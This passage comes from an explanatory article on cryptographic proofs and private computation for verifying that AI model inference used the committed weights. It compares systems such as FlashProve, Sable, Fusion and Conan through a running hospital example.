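With large models, LogUp can miss a false value that is looked up many times. If the server looked up the false value 101 times, the left side would contain 101/(Z − 25), and 101 wraps to 0, so the false lookups would vanish from the sum. Sable's numbers wrap around at a prime of about 2.1 billion, and a proof for 4,096 tokens needs 108 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into 103 groups, each too small for the count of any false value to reach that prime.

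Wrapping causes a similar problem in the linear layers. If numbers wrap at 101, then 139 and 38 are equivalent in the proof. Solberg prevents this by limiting every intermediate value. For example, the weights have 8 bits and the sums in the linear layers stay below 2²⁹, while the prime is close to 2³¹.

The proof also requires exactly reproducible results. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, results depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and a small difference can change one token and then the tokens after it. Most systems therefore prove inference on an integer version of the model. The provider has to serve that same version, which sometimes picks different tokens from the original.

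### Opening the commitment

The client still has to verify that 28 is the right number for the committed weights. Arc would use a KZG commitment for this, which needs a setup with a secret α. Sable uses hashes and an error-correcting code and needs no such secret.

The code treats a block of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at twice as many points as there are weights. Polynomials with different coefficients agree at fewer than half of these points, so changing a single weight changes more than half of the list. The server arranges the list in a Merkle tree, and the roots of such trees form the commitment.

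To evaluate the weights at a point, the server repeatedly folds them in half. With s = 4, the coefficients are 1 − s = −3 and s = 4. The pair 5 and 7 becomes −3·5 + 4·7 = 13, and the pair 6 and 9 becomes 18. With r = 3, 13 and 18 combine to give −2·13 + 3·18 = 28.

The server can fold the encoded list the same way without decoding it. It commits to each shorter list, and the client checks at random positions that each list follows from the previous one. Sable's client checks 153 positions in each block of encoded weights. In practice, the folds use fresh random numbers, and another sumcheck connects the result to the point the client asked about.

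### Making the proof non-interactive

As in Conan and Arc, the client has so far picked each random number only after the server committed to the values that number is used to test.

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the client's random numbers with hashes. The server hashes the statement and everything it has written so far, and uses the result as the next random number. The server cannot choose this number freely, because any change to its messages changes the hash. The finished proof is a file that the hospital, a regulator or a court can check at any time by recomputing the hashes. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens contains about half a million of these random numbers.

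Without a client, however, nobody stops the server after a failed attempt. In Conan, a cheating server succeeds with a probability of about one in 2.2 trillion, and the client stops the first time a check fails. In a non-interactive proof, the server can change an irrelevant detail, hash again and repeat until it succeeds. It can easily make a few trillion attempts, so the chance of success per attempt has to be far lower. Solberg draws the random numbers for the sumchecks from a range of about 2¹²⁴ and puts this chance at 2⁻¹⁰³. A server that computed 2⁶⁰ hashes would succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴³.

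The steps so far do not hide the weights. In the example, the client learns that one combination of the four weights is 28, and four independent equations like this would reveal all of them. A zero-knowledge version adds random masks to everything the client sees, much as Arc adds ω before revealing a value of its polynomial. It must also hide the encoded weights, because each proof reveals some entries in the list.

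### Early systems

In 2021 zkCNN applied sumcheck to convolutions, the linear layers of image classifiers, while other projects compiled models into circuits for general-purpose proof systems. In 2024 zkLLM combined sumcheck with lookups and could prove an inference by a language model of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. According to Solberg, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves an inference by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on a CPU. Both zkLLM and zkGPT use primes of about 250 bits, so wrapping is not a concern, but arithmetic is slow. Solberg calculates that Sable, with its 31-bit prime, is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

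### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on November 2. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They hope such proofs could protect users from secret substitutions and help regulators check that AI companies comply with limits on the pace of development.

FlashProve produces zero-knowledge proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, on a single H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. The proving work depends on the weights in use, and the rest can stay in the computer's main memory. FlashProve needs about 290 GB of main memory.

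Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the prover handles about 110 tokens per second. It reaches this speed only when it proves 24 requests together, which takes almost four minutes. The speed drops to 17.41 tokens per second when it proves one request at a time, according to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. A client could therefore get a proof for 1,024 tokens in about a minute if its request were proved alone, but this would take more than six times as much GPU time per token. A proof is 18.78 MB, and the client needs about 21 seconds to check it on a single processor thread.

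Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much when the ordinary server was at its busiest. Proving every request is therefore too expensive for most commercial uses, although this is a big improvement on earlier systems.

FlashProve also proves less than its headline figures might suggest. A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, too few for a long medical record. Solberg explains that, by default, a proof checks only the one token that the model ranks as most likely to follow the text. That would be enough if the hospital wanted a one-word diagnosis. For longer replies, an optional setting checks every token but accepts some that the model did not rank first. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and if the server cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply.

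A commitment to the weights can be used for only a limited number of proofs. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch. The limit presumably exists because every proof reveals a few more positions in the encoded weights, and the randomness that hides them covers only a fixed number. A single GPU would take almost five years to reach the limit, but a popular service with thousands of GPUs could reach it in a day or so. Making a new commitment takes only about 39 minutes. However, a new hiding commitment to the same weights looks unrelated to the old one, so clients would need further proof that the provider had not switched models.

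The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and also wrote one of the two verifiers in Lean. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three separate versions of the system, and that Anthropic does not promise they match exactly. Errors in the prover matter less than errors in the verifier, because a faulty prover would normally produce proofs that the verifier rejects.

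FlashProve remains a research prototype. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab.

### Sable

Solberg's system proves more about each reply but does not hide the weights. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the random sampling and where the reply ends. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, proving a text of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices.

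Proving inference on one long text takes more time per token than on several short ones, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. A single proof covering four separate texts of 4,096 tokens takes 253 seconds, while a proof for one text of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds. However, whoever checks a combined proof needs to see all the texts it covers, so a provider could not combine requests from different hospitals without revealing each hospital's questions to the others.

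| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (about 17 billion per token) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 41 to 65 tokens per second |
| Proving time compared with serving | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 134.8 to 345.7 MiB |
| Checking time on a CPU, single-threaded | 21 seconds | 19 to 40 seconds |
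| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers by default | One token | The whole reply |

Sable compares less well with serving than the table suggests, because Solberg measured it against a purpose-built program that runs the integer model. Against a faster, widely used serving program that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, its factor for 4,096 tokens rises to about 90, close to FlashProve's.

Sable's tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, gave an even lower ratio of 17, because Solberg's own serving program was slow on this model, taking about 5 seconds compared with 1.86. The proof took 84.7 seconds, only slightly less than for Qwen2.5-32B, although the model uses about a tenth as many weights per token. Per weight in use, FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster than Sable on mixtures of experts.

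Sable is unsuitable for secret models because each proof reveals 153 random positions in every block of encoded weights. Solberg estimates that a client could reconstruct the model after about 19,000 proofs. This does no harm if the model is open. Anyone can also download an open model's weights, recompute the commitment and confirm that it belongs to the right model.

Proof size is another obstacle. Solberg plans to shrink the proofs by recursion, in which the server proves that it ran the verifier on the original proof and that the verifier accepted. The client would then receive only the second, much smaller proof, which could also hide the weights. So far Solberg has built the part that handles hashing and estimates that it would add about 6% to the proving time for 4,096 tokens.

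Other developers have focused on making proofs small or easier to adapt. *NanoZK* reports proofs totalling about 83 KB for a 12-layer model. DeepProve, a Lagrange Labs system that covers all the generated tokens, became open source in June 2026. *DeepProve is open source* (nikkolasg, 2026) describes the system as modular enough that models are easy to add, and lists support for models including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and a version of Llama 2 that still needs optimising.

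### Proving only part of the computation

The simplest way to reduce these costs is to prove fewer answers. The client can decide whether to ask for a proof after it receives an answer, so the server cannot know in advance when it is safe to cheat. If a provider proved one answer in a hundred at 94 times the cost of serving, its GPU costs would roughly double. The hospital would have no proof for the other 99 answers, but a provider that regularly swapped models would soon be asked for a proof it could not give.

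NanoZK can prove a subset of the layers instead of all of them, choosing those where changes would affect the output most. *NanoZK* describes this selection as an efficiency tool and not a cryptographic one. A server that knew which layers ranked lowest could cheat in those layers.

Song's FlashProve-Next proves randomly selected parts of the computation and does not use an integer model. The provider serves its ordinary floating-point model and commits to a record of each computation block's inputs and outputs. A hash determines which blocks and tokens the provider must prove. For each selected block, the proof recalculates the result from the recorded inputs and allows for the rounding error of that one operation. Errors cannot build up from layer to layer, because every block starts from recorded values. In tests on five models, the method rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed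 blocks of matrix products.

In exchange, the guarantee is much weaker. At Song's default setting, a proof shows only that less than half of the computation was wrong, measured by the work involved, and that less than half of the tokens broke the sampling rule. If half of the computation is wrong, each random sample has a 1/2 chance of missing the errors, so 105 samples all miss them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a server that tried 2⁶⁴ times to get a lucky selection would succeed with a probability of only 2⁻⁴¹. FlashProve-Next takes 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in total. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would take 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

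A server could therefore replace 49% of the tokens in every reply without risk of detection. Song argues that this would save the provider less than half of its costs and require it to keep both models in memory. That argument is reasonable for a provider that wants to save money, but a single word can change a diagnosis, and Song explicitly says the system does not protect against small changes to the output.

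Some much larger cheats also pass the checks. Song estimates that a server could save about 70% of the work of processing a text by setting the intermediate values for the early part of the text to zero after the sixth of 80 layers. Only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong. Song considers this trick too exotic to guard against because its only purpose is to fool the checks, but a malicious server, as cryptographers define it, would use such a trick.

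Sampling has not yet made the proofs quick to produce, either. A proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller than the one in Sable's main tests. The number of samples does not grow with the model, so the method may compare better on larger models. Checking an 8 MiB proof takes only about 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet proved that the faster version of the prover, which produced these figures, hides the weights.

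A design that cryptographers published in March 2026 sacrifices more certainty for much greater speed. The server commits to all the model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree, then opens only a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, though the proofs are somewhat larger. The method relies on the observation that models that behave differently also have very different intermediate values, so a random path is likely to include a discrepancy. Experiments with the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama 2 7B supported this.

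A server that changes only a few values is more likely to escape detection, because the checked paths may miss them. If 1% of paths contain an error, a check of 100 random paths will find none of them about 37% of the time. The method therefore works best when an auditor checks many answers or when a provider would face a heavy penalty if caught even once.

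## Whether the committed model is the advertised one

As Anthropic describes provable inference, a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Because the provider chooses what to commit to, it could commit to random noise, and every tag and proof described so far would still pass. Neither private inference nor zero-knowledge proofs prevent this. How a client can check that the committed model is the advertised one depends mainly on whether the weights are public.

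### Open weights

If the developer has released the weights, anyone can download them, recompute the commitment and compare it with the published one. This works with Sable because its commitment contains no random string, so the same weights always give the same value. A hiding commitment of the form H(W, r) can be checked this way only if the server reveals r.

Everyone also has to start from the same integers. Developers usually release weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, and converting them to integers involves choices, such as how to scale each column. Solberg therefore publishes a deterministic program for the conversion. Computers can also round exponentials differently when building the lookup tables, so the program recalculates any entry close to a rounding boundary to 60 digits.

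In Sable, a second published value covers everything outside the weight commitment, including the tables, the scaling factors and the biases (learned numbers that a layer adds to its sums). A client that checked only the weight commitment would not notice if the server had changed the biases. Under Solberg's rule, the client takes both values from a public registry and never from the server. If the model is open, anyone can recompute both values, so nobody has to trust the registry.

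Recomputing the commitment also confirms that the weights lie between −127 and 127. Sable's security proof assumes this range because larger weights could make the sums wrap around. With a closed model, the server would have to prove the range separately for every version.

A hospital might want private inference on an open model because it lacks the hardware to run the model itself. Authenticated weights have no hash to recompute, but the hospital, as the client, can still check them against the downloaded weights. After the server has authenticated its weights, the client picks random coefficients, and the server reveals the resulting linear combination of its weights and that combination's tag. With the earlier weights 5 and 7 and the coefficients 2 and 3, the server reveals 2·5 + 3·7 = 31 and the tag 2·3 + 3·16 = 54. The client calculates K = 2·20 + 3·60 = 220, which wraps to 18, and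 finds that 18 + 37·31 = 1165 wraps to 54, so the tag is valid. The downloaded weights also give 31. If any weight differed, the two totals would match with probability only 1/p. The check reveals nothing secret, because the weights are already public.

Either check can establish, for example, that the server is using a particular release of Llama. The hospital still has to decide whether that model suits its patients, but because the weights are open, it can test a copy or read what others have found.

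### Accuracy proofs for closed weights

If the weights are secret, the client has nothing to compare the commitment with. A regulator could inspect the model and sign the commitment, as in the schemes described earlier. Otherwise, the client has to test how well the committed model performs.

Conan's first phase is a test of this kind. The server authenticates its weights, receives a set of labelled samples and proves in zero knowledge that the model's accuracy on them reaches an agreed threshold. The client learns only whether the model passed. Since the server knows both the weights and the samples, it can do the calculation itself and prove it with QuickSilver. Later queries use the same authenticated weights, so the server cannot switch models after the test.

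The test and the queries also use the same arithmetic. Mystique, on which Chen and colleagues base part of this phase, switches to floating-point numbers for the non-linear layers. Conan uses fixed-point numbers throughout, which avoids resource-intensive conversions.

For the CIFAR-10 model, this phase took 70.59 seconds and 128.92 MB on the fast network, and the client needs it only once. The much smaller MNIST model took 58.54 seconds and 101.79 MB. Chen and colleagues report these figures for a single input. If time and communication grew in proportion to the number of inputs, a test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about 20 hours and 129 GB. It would probably take much less, because the two models differ far more in size than in time or communication, which suggests that most of both goes to a fixed setup.

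Accuracy proofs should be feasible for language models too. MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. In Solberg's tests, prompts with five worked examples before each question averaged about 700 tokens. At FlashProve's 110 tokens per second, one GPU would take about 25 hours to prove all the answers. FlashProve checks a single token by default, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. But some prompts would exceed its limit of 1,024 tokens, and the client would see every answer instead of just the score.

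### Who picks the test

In Conan, the client picks the test samples, so the server can't choose ones its model gets right. The client should pick them only after the server has authenticated its weights. If the hospital sent its test images first, the server could train a poor model to memorise their labels.

The order helps only if the samples are new to the server. If the client uses a public benchmark, the server may already have trained on it. The hospital's own labelled scans would make a better test, but the accuracy proof requires showing them to the server, which the hospital is not allowed to do. The hospital also could not reuse them to test the next version, because the server would have already seen them.

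Even a fair test measures a model's performance only on the kinds of input the test contains. A model that reads adults' X-rays well may do badly on children's. A model with a hidden behaviour triggered by a rare pattern can score as well as one without it, because random test samples are unlikely to contain the pattern.

### How much a test score shows

Suppose a server claims an accuracy of 98%, and its model gets 98 of 100 test samples right. The standard error of a measured accuracy p on n samples is

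√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 1.4 percentage points here. Going two standard errors either way would give a range that extends past 100%, so the table uses Wilson's method, which works better near the ends of the scale.

| | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98 | 980 |
| Standard error | 1.4 points | 0.44 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy | 93.0% to 99.4% | 96.9% to 98.7% |
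| Chance that a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores at least 98% | 12% | Less than one in a million |

With 100 samples, a model that makes two and a half times as many mistakes as advertised still has a one in eight chance of passing. A test with 1,000 samples rules this out, but cutting its margin of error by a factor of ten would take 100,000 samples.

An accuracy test therefore cannot reliably detect small differences between models. The 8-bit copy of Llama-3 70B in the tests by Cai and colleagues scored only 0.33 points below the original. Measuring a score that precisely takes about 60,000 questions, more than four times as many as MMLU contains. An accuracy proof shows that the committed model does well enough on the test, but another model could do equally well. That may not matter to the hospital, which wants correct diagnoses, but it would matter to a regulator that approved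 one particular model.

### Testing without a commitment

Fusion, the protocol by Dong and colleagues, tests the server without a commitment or a zero-knowledge proof. The client starts with R queries of its own and T public samples whose labels it knows. It makes B copies of each query, shuffles all RB + T inputs and runs an ordinary semi-honest protocol on each one. The server cannot see the inputs, so it does not know which are tests. The client then checks that the model labelled enough of the public samples correctly and that all B copies of each query got the same answer.

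Suppose the server wants to falsify some of the answers. If it tampers with a public sample, it lowers its measured accuracy, and Dong and colleagues assume for simplicity that this gives it away. If it tampers with only some copies of a query, the answers disagree. It therefore has to hit every copy of one or more queries and nothing else. To falsify i queries, it must pick the right iB inputs. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(RB + T, iB) possible choices, of which C(R, i) work, so the chance of success is

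C(R, i) / C(RB + T, iB).

With two queries, two copies of each and two public samples, there are six inputs and 15 ways to pick two of them. Two of the 15 pairs consist of both copies of one query, so the server succeeds with probability 2/15. If it tries to falsify both queries, its chance falls to 1/15. Dong and colleagues prove that, whenever T is at least B, the server does best by attacking a single query. Its chance is then at most

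R / C(RB + T, B).

In one of the paper's settings, R is 512, B is 5 and T is 100, which gives 2,660 inputs. There are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose five of these, and 512 of them work. The server's chance is therefore about one in 2.2 trillion, or 2⁻⁴¹, which meets the target of 2⁻⁴⁰.

The method suits large batches. With 512 queries, the client runs the model 5.2 times per query. With eight queries, it needs eight copies of each query, or 20.5 runs per query. A hospital with a single urgent scan would need nine copies of it and 100 public samples, for a total of 109 runs.

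Dong and colleagues compared Fusion with LevioSA, a maliciously secure protocol that does not check accuracy. On 1,845 speech samples and a four-layer network, Fusion took 0.72 minutes and used 0.67 GiB of data, while LevioSA took 34.6 minutes and used 20.7 GiB. Fusion was 48 times faster and used 31 times less data.

They also ran ResNet50, a full-size image classifier, on a slow network, where it averaged 8.7 minutes and 10.1 GiB per query over the batch of 512. The client cannot trust any answer until it has all 512, which would take about three days and 5 TiB. A batch of eight would take about four and a half hours.

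The paper reports that Fusion is 1.18 times faster than CrypTFlow2, which offers only semi-honest security. But Fusion was running on Cheetah, a faster semi-honest protocol than CrypTFlow2, and Fusion's checks multiply the work by 5.2.

### What Fusion's checks miss

The figure of one in 2.2 trillion applies to a server that treats some inputs differently. A server that uses a worse model for the whole batch gives consistent answers, so only the 100 public samples can expose it. With the 95% threshold that Dong and colleagues give as an example, a model with a true accuracy of 90% passes about one time in 17.

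They chose 100 samples after trying nine sizes from 80 to 120 on six datasets. At 100, the measured accuracy varied the least and stayed within about two points of the model's accuracy on a large test set. More samples should always reduce the variation, so the minimum at 100 is probably a coincidence. Because there is no commitment, the server can use a different model for the next batch.

Chen and colleagues raise the more serious objection that Fusion checks only the answers. Because the underlying protocol is semi-honest, a server can answer every input correctly and still read the client's data. Garbled circuits allow this when the server writes them, as do some forms of oblivious transfer when the server is the receiver. Dong and colleagues tested Fusion on four semi-honest protocols, and according to Chen and colleagues, each depends on one of these two primitives.

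The objection seems right. Fusion's security proof reuses the semi-honest protocol's simulator for a server that cheats, but semi-honest security guarantees a simulator only for a server that follows the protocol. A leak that leaves the diagnoses correct may be worse for a hospital than a wrong diagnosis, because nobody would notice the leak.

Hiding test samples among real queries is still useful in a protocol with malicious security. The hospital could send labelled scans through Conan as ordinary queries and count the correct answers itself. The server would never see the scans, so the hospital could use confidential ones and reuse them to test the next version. It would not need extra copies, because the tags already ensure that every answer comes from the same weights. At Conan's speed, 100 CIFAR-10 images would take about 73 minutes and 151 GB, and 1,000 would take about 12 hours and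 1.5 TB. The company might prefer the accuracy proof, which reveals only whether its model passed.

### What integer arithmetic changes

The server commits to an integer version of the original model, and the two sometimes give different answers. In small image classifiers the difference is usually negligible. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixed-point arithmetic had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it. Conan uses 44-bit numbers, which allow ample precision.

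Proof systems for language models use much shorter numbers. Solberg compared Sable's integer models with the 16-bit originals on ordinary text, MMLU, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so higher perplexity means lower quality.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions where the integer model ranks the same token first as the original | 86.3% | 82.4% | 88.7% |
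| The same for a common 8-bit floating-point version | 95.5% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Increase in perplexity, integer model | 8.3% | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| MMLU score, original and integer | 83.2%, 81.8% | 81.8%, 80.4% | 79.6%, 78.0% |
| GSM8K score, original and integer | 88.6%, 88.0% | 93.9%, 92.2% | 92.7%, 91.4% |

The test scores fall by less than two points, but the generated texts soon diverge. If disagreements occurred independently at 13.7% of positions, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B would match the original for ten tokens in a row only about 23% of the time. The style can also change. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 92 for the original.

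Greater precision would recover some of the loss. In Qwen2.5-32B, about 37% of the gap in perplexity comes from storing queries and keys, the numbers that attention compares, in 8 bits. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits would increase proving time by 30% for 4,096 tokens and by 68% for 16,384.

According to Solberg, the top-ranked token differs between FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Solberg also says that FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks. They started from a third party's 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, so the committed weights are two conversions away from the ones Meta trained.

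A provider therefore has to publish test results for the integer model and serve that model, because the original model's score does not apply to it. The alternatives that keep the original arithmetic give weaker guarantees. Song's FlashProve-Next leaves the provider's floating-point model unchanged and allows for the rounding error of each operation. *TOPLOC* describes a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values that someone with the weights can check. In the paper's tests, this check detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. But it is statistical, and a client that is not allowed to see the weights cannot use it.

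### Model size

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider with secret weights can produce a valid proof for a large architecture while doing far less computation than the architecture suggests. The result does not apply to weights that are public or tied to a public reference. Even under this attack, the answers come from the committed weights, so an accuracy test remains meaningful, but a client that pays by the number of parameters cannot rely on the proof to justify the price.

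### Settings beyond the weights

The right weights can still give wrong answers if the settings used with them are wrong. For the hospital's image classifier, these settings include how to scale the brightness of each pixel and which output stands for which disease. If the server swapped two labels in the published list, the diagnoses would be wrong even though the cryptography worked. An accuracy test would catch this if it used the same list.

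Language models also depend on a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered tokens that the model reads. A Sable proof is about those numbers, so Solberg has the client run the tokenizer. The client must also receive the complete sequence, including any system prompt (the instructions that the provider places before the user's text). If the server secretly added a prompt, its proof would be about a different sequence, and the client would reject it.

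The provider also has to fix the sampling settings, which in Sable's statement include the temperature (how much randomness to allow) and the maximum length of a reply. Because of rounding in the sampling step, Sable's integer model can never pick a token that is less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the most likely one. This rarely matters in ordinary text, but a client that wanted the original model's full range of answers would not get it.

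CommitLLM, an audit protocol for open models that the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems developed with LambdaClass, also treats these as separate problems. A provider could use the right weights but alter how the model picks tokens, or edit the finished text before sending it.

Many companies want to keep their system prompts secret. Song's proofs can hide them from the client, along with the model's reasoning. A provider could commit to a secret prompt just as it commits to secret weights. Clients could then be sure that the prompt stays the same, but they would not know what it contains. For example, the prompt could tell the model to recommend the company's own products and still pass every check.

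## Combining private computation with checkable proofs

Conan keeps the hospital's scans private, but its checks convince only the hospital. A zero-knowledge proof of inference can convince anyone, but the server has to see the scans to produce it. If a system had both properties, the hospital could prove to a court that a diagnosis came from the committed model without showing the scan to the court or the company.

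Private computation and checkable proofs are hard to combine because the prover normally needs every value in the computation, and private inference prevents any one party from having them all. In the earlier example, the client holds 30 and the server holds 8 after the linear layer, and neither knows that the layer's output is 38. Alghazwi, Bontekoe and colleagues note in *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* that most proof systems do not natively support a secret split among several provers.

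The parties could run the whole proving program inside a secure protocol. In *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs*, Ozdemir and Boneh (2022) expect this to be millions of times slower than ordinary computation, because proving and secure computation are each thousands of times slower on their own.

### Publishing a record that anyone can audit

*Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) adapts SPDZ so that outsiders can check its results. Clients give secret shares of their inputs to a few servers, as they might in an electronic election. The servers compute on the shares and publish a transcript.

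The method relies on commitments that anyone can add together, such as Pedersen commitments. If the transcript contains a commitment to every input, an auditor can repeat all the additions on the commitments without learning the values. Multiplications need some preparation. To multiply a shared 5 by a shared 2, the servers use three shared numbers that they prepared earlier, say 3, 9 and their product, 27. They reveal the differences 5 − 3 = 2 and 2 − 9 = −7, which hide the inputs because 3 and 9 were random. The product is then

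27 + 2·9 + (−7)·3 + 2·(−7) = 10.

Since 2 and −7 are now public, this formula only adds shared numbers and multiplies them by known ones. The servers can apply it to their shares, and the auditor can apply it to the commitments to 3, 9 and 27. At the end, the servers open the output, and the auditor checks that it matches the commitment it computed. The auditor also needs evidence that the prepared numbers were right, because 28 in place of 27 would change the answer to 11.

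The audit detects a wrong output even if every server is corrupt. The inputs are not private in that case, because the servers can pool their shares and read them. The servers do about twice as much work to compute an answer as they would in SPDZ. The auditor's work is the bigger problem for a neural network, because it grows in proportion to the size of the computation.

### Writing one proof together

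Instead of using a long transcript, Ozdemir and Boneh have the parties jointly produce a short proof, called a collaborative proof. Ozdemir and Boneh found that much of the work in some proof systems consists of linear operations, which each party can do on its own shares without sending messages.

KZG commitments are a good example. The commitment to the weights 5 and 7 encodes the value of the polynomial 5z + 7z² at a secret point α. If α were 3, the value would be 78. Suppose one party holds the shares 81 and 60 and the other holds 25 and 48, with numbers wrapping around at 101 as before. The first party's shares give 81·3 + 60·9 = 783, which wraps to 76. The second party's give 25·3 + 48·9 = 507, which wraps to 2. The two results add up to 78, so the parties can commit to their shares separately and add the commitments. They can also do the division in a KZG proof separately on their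 shares and add the results, because the divisor is public.

Hash functions do not have this property. The hash of 81 and the hash of 25 do not add up to the hash of 5, and even hash functions designed for this kind of setting need hundreds of multiplications each. The provers could build a separate Merkle tree for each party's shares, but the proof size and checking time would then grow with the number of parties. Sable also commits to the weights with Merkle trees, so it would have the same problem.

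For the hospital, a collaborative proof would work roughly as follows:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, and the hospital publishes one to the scan.
2. The two run the model in a secure protocol and keep shares of all the intermediate values.
3. They use the shares to write one proof that the answer follows from the committed weights and the committed scan.
4. A court checks the proof against the two commitments, without taking part in the protocol.

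The proof remains convincing even if the hospital and the company conspire, because a group can't forge a proof any more easily than one party can. It shows only that the provers collectively know the secrets, not which prover knows which secret. With a suitable protocol, each party's data stays private as long as that party is honest.

Ozdemir and Boneh tested three proof systems over a 3 Gb/s connection. With three provers, of whom at most one was malicious, a large proof took about as long as with a single prover. Protecting against malicious behavior by all but one of the provers roughly doubled the time. They estimate that a proof with about a million constraints (the basic equations of the proof) costs three cents with two provers and half a cent with one.

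These figures do not include computing the answer or preparing the random multiplications. Proving a neural network's computation would still be slow. Checking the size of a number takes about one constraint per bit, so the 173,000 ReLUs in Conan's CIFAR-10 network would need about 7.6 million constraints if the numbers had 44 bits. Ozdemir and Boneh measured 488 microseconds per constraint for two provers on a single thread. At that rate, proving the ReLUs alone would take about an hour, while Conan answers a query in 43.54 seconds. An hour might be acceptable for a disputed diagnosis, but not for every scan.

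### Interactive proofs from several servers

A hospital and a model owner can also hand the work to several cloud servers, each of which holds shares of the weights and the input. In *Confidential and Verifiable Machine Learning Delegations on the Cloud*, Wu, Homsi and Zhang have the servers compute on these shares and jointly answer the client's challenges in an interactive proof. The answer is certain to be correct even if all the servers are malicious, but the data stays private only if at least one of them is honest.

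If all the servers collude, they can combine their shares and read the scan without the client noticing. They still cannot make the client accept a wrong diagnosis, except with negligible probability, because the proof's soundness does not depend on who writes it.

Sumcheck works well on shares. The client's random numbers are public, so each server can combine the rows of its share of the weight matrix by itself. Only the rounds that follow multiply shared numbers by each other. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the 12 rounds need about 12,000 such products in total, while computing the layer takes 16.8 million. The proof therefore adds little communication for linear layers.

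Non-linear layers are harder to prove because a lookup proof requires a count of how often the computation used each row of the table, and no single server can see those counts. The servers have to compute the counts on shares as well, or prove these layers another way.

A proof lets the hospital detect a wrong answer but not recover the right one. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a semi-honest third party, a role the client can take. Each server holds commitments to all the shares and encrypted copies of them. The third party holds the decryption keys but not the encrypted copies. If a server cheats, the others report it, and the third party checks the accusation against the commitments. It then publishes the key to the cheater's share, so the remaining servers can recover that share and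 continue without restarting.

With n servers, this works as long as at most n − 2 are malicious. If n − 1 are malicious, the protocol aborts, because publishing all their shares would let the last server reconstruct the input. The protocol supports only additions and multiplications, so Wang and colleagues replaced the network's non-linear functions with squaring.

Checking commitments during the computation makes it much slower. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with two servers, an earlier protocol of this kind takes about 800 times as long as MP-SPDZ if it uses Pedersen commitments. A later version with lattice-based commitments takes about 20 times as long.

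### Proofs about encrypted inputs

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers, so it can run a whole neural network without help from the client. The server cannot decrypt these numbers, but it sees every encrypted value in the computation, so it can write an ordinary proof about the computation by itself.

A toy encryption scheme shows how. The client has a secret key, 11, and encrypts a number m as a pair (u, 11·u + m), where u is random. With u = 10, the input 2 becomes (10, 112), which wraps to (10, 11). With u = 6, the input 4 becomes (6, 70). The server applies the weights 5 and 7 to both halves:

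5·10 + 7·6 = 92, and
5·11 + 7·70 = 545, which wraps to 40.

The client decrypts (92, 40) by calculating 40 − 11·92 = −972, which wraps to 38, the correct output. The server proves that the committed weights, 5 and 7, turn the encrypted inputs into the encrypted output. This is the same statement as in a zero-knowledge proof of inference, except that x and y are encrypted.

The client chose 10 and 6, so it learns an equation about the weights from the answer, 92. The server therefore adds a fresh encryption of zero to the encrypted result, which changes both halves of the ciphertext but not the decrypted answer. The proof must also show that the server did this correctly.

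In principle, this combination gives the hospital everything it wants from a single server. Even if the server is malicious, only the hospital can decrypt the scan, and anyone can check the proof. The proof also protects the hospital's key, because the hospital can reject a damaged result before decrypting it. Otherwise, a server could deliberately damage results and learn about the key from which ones the hospital complained about.

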